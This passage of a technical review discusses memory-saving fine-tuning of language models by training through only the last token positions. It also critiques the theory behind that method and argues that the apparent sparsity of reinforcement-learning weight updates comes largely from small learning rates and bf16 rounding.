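| Commonsense questions | 83.1% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 95 GB | 89 GB |
| Mathematics | 82.9% | 39.9% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 95 GB | 88 GB |
| Questions about images | 72.8% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 73.5% | 168 GB | 140 GB |
| Questions about videos | 60.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 113 GB | 109 GB |

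Depending on the task, training through 100 to 500 positions was enough to match training through all positions. Some scores were slightly higher than with full training, but the differences could easily be noise. With LoRA on the video questions, no number of positions tested matched full training (56.3% at best, against 57.9%). At M = 300, the memory saving was only 4% to 17%, because the weights and the optimiser's running averages still take up the same space.

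Long answers need a much larger budget. Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to follow instructions in texts of 8,192 tokens. They also tried gradient checkpointing, an older technique that discards activations and recomputes them during the backward pass.

| Positions trained | Perplexity | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.14 | 293 GB |
| 5,000 | 8.11 | 276 GB |
| 2,000 | 8.61 | 224 GB |
| 500 | 9.12 | 211 GB |
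| All, with checkpointing | 8.14 | 193 GB |

Checkpointing alone used less memory than backpropagating through only 500 positions, and it keeps the exact gradient, though it took 24% longer than ordinary training. Combining it with M = 2,500 saved another 5% of memory at about the same perplexity, so dropping positions adds a modest saving to checkpointing but doesn't replace it.

The last-M rule did far better than random selection when the budget was small. With 100 positions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 76.2% for TokenTune. Kowsher and Chen take this as support for their theory, but a simpler explanation is that random selection can miss the answer, which comes at the end in question answering and is often the only part with a loss. If the answer takes up 5 of 500 positions, 10 random positions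 miss it completely about 90% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, TokenTune scored 62.2% at every budget up to 100 positions, the same as always answering "yes". It seems to have learned nothing there, which a lack of training signal would explain better than a lack of capacity at early positions. The budgets in the tables also fit this explanation, since they grow with the length of the answer.

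### What the effective rank measures

The theoretical case begins with the claim that each position offers only a few directions for training. Take N training texts, and for each one compute the gradient of the output at position t with respect to all the weights. Let K be the N×N table of dot products between these gradients. Kowsher and Chen define the effective rank as

effective rank = sum of the eigenvalues of K / largest eigenvalue,

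where each eigenvalue is the amount of K that lies along one direction. If all the gradients were parallel, the result would be 1. If they all had the same length and were at right angles, it would be N. The reported values for RoBERTa-base, SmolLM2-135M and Llama 3-8B are between 1.5 and 5.2.

For these numbers, Kowsher and Chen computed K from the hidden states after the last layer, not from gradients. The two methods give the same table only if training changes nothing but the output matrix. Hidden states from different texts can have a large part in common, which by itself lowers the effective rank. If the common part accounts for half of the average squared length, the effective rank can't exceed 2, however varied the other half is.

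The effective rank can also be low when the eigenvalues have a long tail. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and 200 others are 1 each. The effective rank is 300/100 = 3, but it takes 186 directions to cover 95% of the total. Llama 3-8B is similar. With 500 texts, its effective rank was between 2.4 and 5.2, yet covering 95% took 176 to 199 directions. In RoBERTa-base, the number of directions needed for 95% rose from at most 26 with 30 texts to between 513 and 902 with 2,000 texts, while the effective rank hardly changed. The low effective ranks therefore show that one direction dominates, but they don't imply that training through a position is limited to fewer than six directions.

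### Gradient that the theory counts and the procedure cuts

The theory starts from the gradient of the output at position t with respect to all the weights, including their use at earlier positions to compute the keys and values that t attends to. The training procedure computes those keys and values under a stop-gradient when the earlier position is outside the last M positions, so it omits part of the gradient that the theory includes.

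In the two-position model from the discussion of myopic training, position 1 computes h = 2w and position 2 outputs w + h/2. By the theory's definition, the output of position 2 changes by 2 for each unit of w. If only position 2 is trainable, the procedure measures a change of 1, because it omits the half that passes through h.

Kowsher and Chen's theorem about later positions avoids this problem by using hidden states in place of gradients. This amounts to training only the output matrix, so no gradient reaches an earlier position. But their experiments train every layer. Their theory therefore either includes gradient that the procedure doesn't use or covers far fewer weights than the procedure trains.

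Another weakness of the theorem is its assumption that a single linear map, the same for all texts, recovers the hidden state at each position from the state at the next without lengthening any vector. Kowsher and Chen fitted such a map to 512 texts and found errors no larger than rounding error. But 512 is fewer than the number of entries in each vector, which is 576 in SmolLM2-135M and 4,096 in Llama 3-8B. With fewer texts than entries, a linear map can fit almost any data perfectly, including random vectors, so we can't infer anything about the model from the tiny error. They tested the condition on length with a different map, fitted to the output of an attention layer. They also report that the positions followed the order predicted by the theorem at every step in Llama 3-8B. However, the theorem implies that the last position alone can reach every prediction that all positions together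 can reach, yet with M = 10 the accuracy in mathematics was less than half that of full training. Kowsher and Chen attribute the gap to the need for stable optimisation.

The experiments also fit a more modest explanation that doesn't depend on the theory. All positions share the same weights, so a weight update computed from the last positions also applies at the earlier ones. If different positions contribute similar gradients, leaving some out changes the size of the sum more than its direction, and Adam removes most of the effect of size. The gradient at the skipped positions would then be redundant rather than small.

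One of Kowsher and Chen's results suggests that the gradient at positions before the last 100 isn't close to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on one set of science questions, then tested it on four other benchmarks. Full training lowered the average score on those benchmarks by 6.6 points, while training through only the last 100 positions lowered it by 1.5 points. The restricted training also did slightly better on the science questions (76.4% against 72.8%), so the extra gradient changed the model but didn't help with the task.

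### Why pretraining is different

A pretrained model already produces keys and values that later positions can use, and fine-tuning adjusts them only slightly. In one of Kowsher and Chen's runs on Llama 3-8B, the average change was at most 1.1% in every group of weights. A model that starts from random weights still has to learn to produce useful keys and values. Blocking the gradient through earlier keys and values hurt performance in the small models that Rofin and colleagues trained from scratch.

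Fine-tuning and pretraining also differ in where the loss comes from. In fine-tuning on questions and answers, the whole loss can come from a short answer at the end, which the last M positions cover. In pretraining, the model learns from predicting every token. Training through only the last 500 positions of an 8,192-token text would discard 94% of those predictions after running a forward pass over all of them. Kowsher and Chen say their results don't extend to training from scratch, and they expect the theory to fail when a model has to adapt to a very different domain.

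### Dropping chunks of a long text

A method can also skip most of the backward pass without assuming that the missing gradient is small. *Training Long-Context LLMs Efficiently via Chunk-wise Optimization* (2025) introduces SpaCO, which splits a long text into k chunks and backpropagates through t of them, chosen at random, at each training step. If t is 1, no gradient passes between chunks, and the model can learn only local dependencies from that step. If t is larger, some gradient paths between chunks remain.

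Leaving out a chunk breaks every path that passes through it, so paths through many chunks are lost most often. SpaCO multiplies each path by k/t to try to make the average over many random selections equal the full gradient. With 8 chunks and 4 kept, a path through one chunk is kept half the time, and doubling it restores its average contribution. A path through three chunks is kept only one time in 14. If the factor of 2 applies once per chunk, this path is multiplied by 8, which restores only 57% of its average contribution. The correction would be exact if SpaCO selected each chunk independently. Either way, paths that are rarely kept and have large multipliers make single steps noisy.

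This makes the same tradeoff as training on a random batch of texts instead of the whole dataset. It works even if the gradient isn't sparse, as long as the noise averages out over many steps. TokenTune samples in a similar way but without the correction, so averaging doesn't remove its error.

### Which parameters reinforcement learning changes

In most of a transformer, few weights have a gradient of exactly zero. Each position contributes the product of an input entry and a backward-vector entry to a weight's gradient, so its contribution is zero only if one of those entries is zero. The gradient for the whole text is zero only if every position's contribution is zero or the contributions cancel. The input embedding table is an exception when it is separate from the output matrix, because only the rows for tokens in the text receive gradient.

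Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported the surprising result that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. This training uses rewards or preferences for whole answers instead of a text to imitate. They compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In one run, using a method called PRIME, about 20% of the parameters were consistently updated. Another 8% received gradients that cancelled out over the run, and about 70% seemed untouched throughout.

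Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed in the original run. The resulting models scored at least as well as the fully trained ones. With PRIME, the model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8% after full training. The researchers conclude that learning takes place in a small subnetwork and that the other parameters contribute little.

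This conclusion depends on what "unchanged" means. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits, and near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart. A weight that small could therefore move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

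### Small steps and coarse rounding

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gradient while training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the parameters received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 weights kept the same value.

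Rounding explains how both can be true. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00006 is lost in rounding. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 0.000003. A weight that starts exactly on a bf16 value therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. In general, the change needed is about 1/256 of the weight's size, so larger weights take more steps.

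The training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small changes accumulate, so rounding only delays an update. Without such a copy, the update is lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training without this copy, updating only the last k blocks of a model. With ordinary rounding, the best learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/√k. With stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/k and matched the best rate for 32-bit training. The best rate was thus higher with ordinary rounding, as one would expect if ordinary rounding suppresses small updates.

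Most of the sparsity requires both small steps and coarse rounding. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the previously unchanged weights began to change. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite a result from *RL's Razor* (2025) that the sparsity largely disappears when training uses 32-bit weights.

Zhu and colleagues argue that they still aren't sufficient. If the 32-bit copy accumulates every update, a steady drift should eventually show up in bf16, but many weights stay the same through hundreds or thousands of steps. They found that five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute this to the geometry of the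 pretrained model, which steers updates towards certain regions of each matrix.

Simpler causes could explain part of this. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves like a random walk, so in the example above it would take about 400 steps to travel as far as a steady drift does in 20. The overlap could also come from rounding, because the rounding threshold is proportional to a weight's size, so small weights change most easily. All five runs start with the same small weights, and the chance level doesn't account for this. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap disappears when they rotate the model's matrices in a way that preserves its outputs. But the rotation also changes which weights are small, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

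### The changes that rounding hides

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows that hiding the updates to weights that appear unchanged can do harm, so those weights matter. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the practice answers is usually a bf16 copy of the 32-bit weights. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copy's weights changed per step, and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit version.

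In one experiment, a single training step on 64 logic puzzles, with a learning rate of 0.000001, raised the model's accuracy from 17% to 84% when it answered with its 32-bit weights. A copy with the weights rounded to bf16 was still at 19% after three steps. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes of about a millionth per weight, which are far too small to appear in most bf16 values.

Gao and Gao then replaced ordinary rounding with an unbiased rule and computed the gradient on the rounded copy. Unbiased rounding alone made training collapse. With both changes together, the new method was ahead by more than a point in 18 of 25 matched comparisons and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Zhu and colleagues report that the 32-bit training in *RL's Razor* didn't improve task performance, so the benefit may depend on the task and the training set-up.

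The frozen-weight experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues shows that training a subset of the weights can be enough, but not that the other weights did nothing in ordinary training. They chose the subset after a full run had shown which weights changed most visibly. They also cite as evidence that the partly frozen model and the fully trained one agree on every weight to within 0.0001. But at a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight needs about 100 steps in the same direction to move that far, so many weights might pass this test whether or not they were frozen.

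### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changes far more weights. Zhu and colleagues recounted the unchanged weights in public models with a test that matches bf16's precision:

| Model family | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.8% | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 69.5% to 79.9% |
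| Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |

The lowest values for reinforcement learning, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from unusually long training on mixed data. This fits the rounding explanation, since more weights can cross a threshold over more steps.

Reinforcement learning itself may not cause the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when the training answers came from the model itself. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left only 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. They conclude that the main factor is how close the training data is to what the model would already write. The learning rate is another likely factor, because reinforcement learning typically uses a lower one to keep training stable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 destabilised training.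 Comparisons between public models can't separate the effects of the data and the learning rate, because the developers chose them together.

### Sparse changes in many directions

Reinforcement learning changes few weights, but those changes are spread over many directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to weight matrices had, on average, more than 99% of the highest possible rank, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same. A matrix with few nonzero entries can still have full rank, as the identity matrix does.

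Rounding may cause some of this rank. Suppose an update adds the same amount to all four entries of a 2×2 matrix, so the update has rank one. If only the two weights on the diagonal are small enough for the change to survive rounding, the stored update has rank two. Rank also counts every direction equally, however little of the update lies along it. A stored update can therefore have nearly full rank even if learning needs only a few directions. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even when it limits each matrix's change to rank one.
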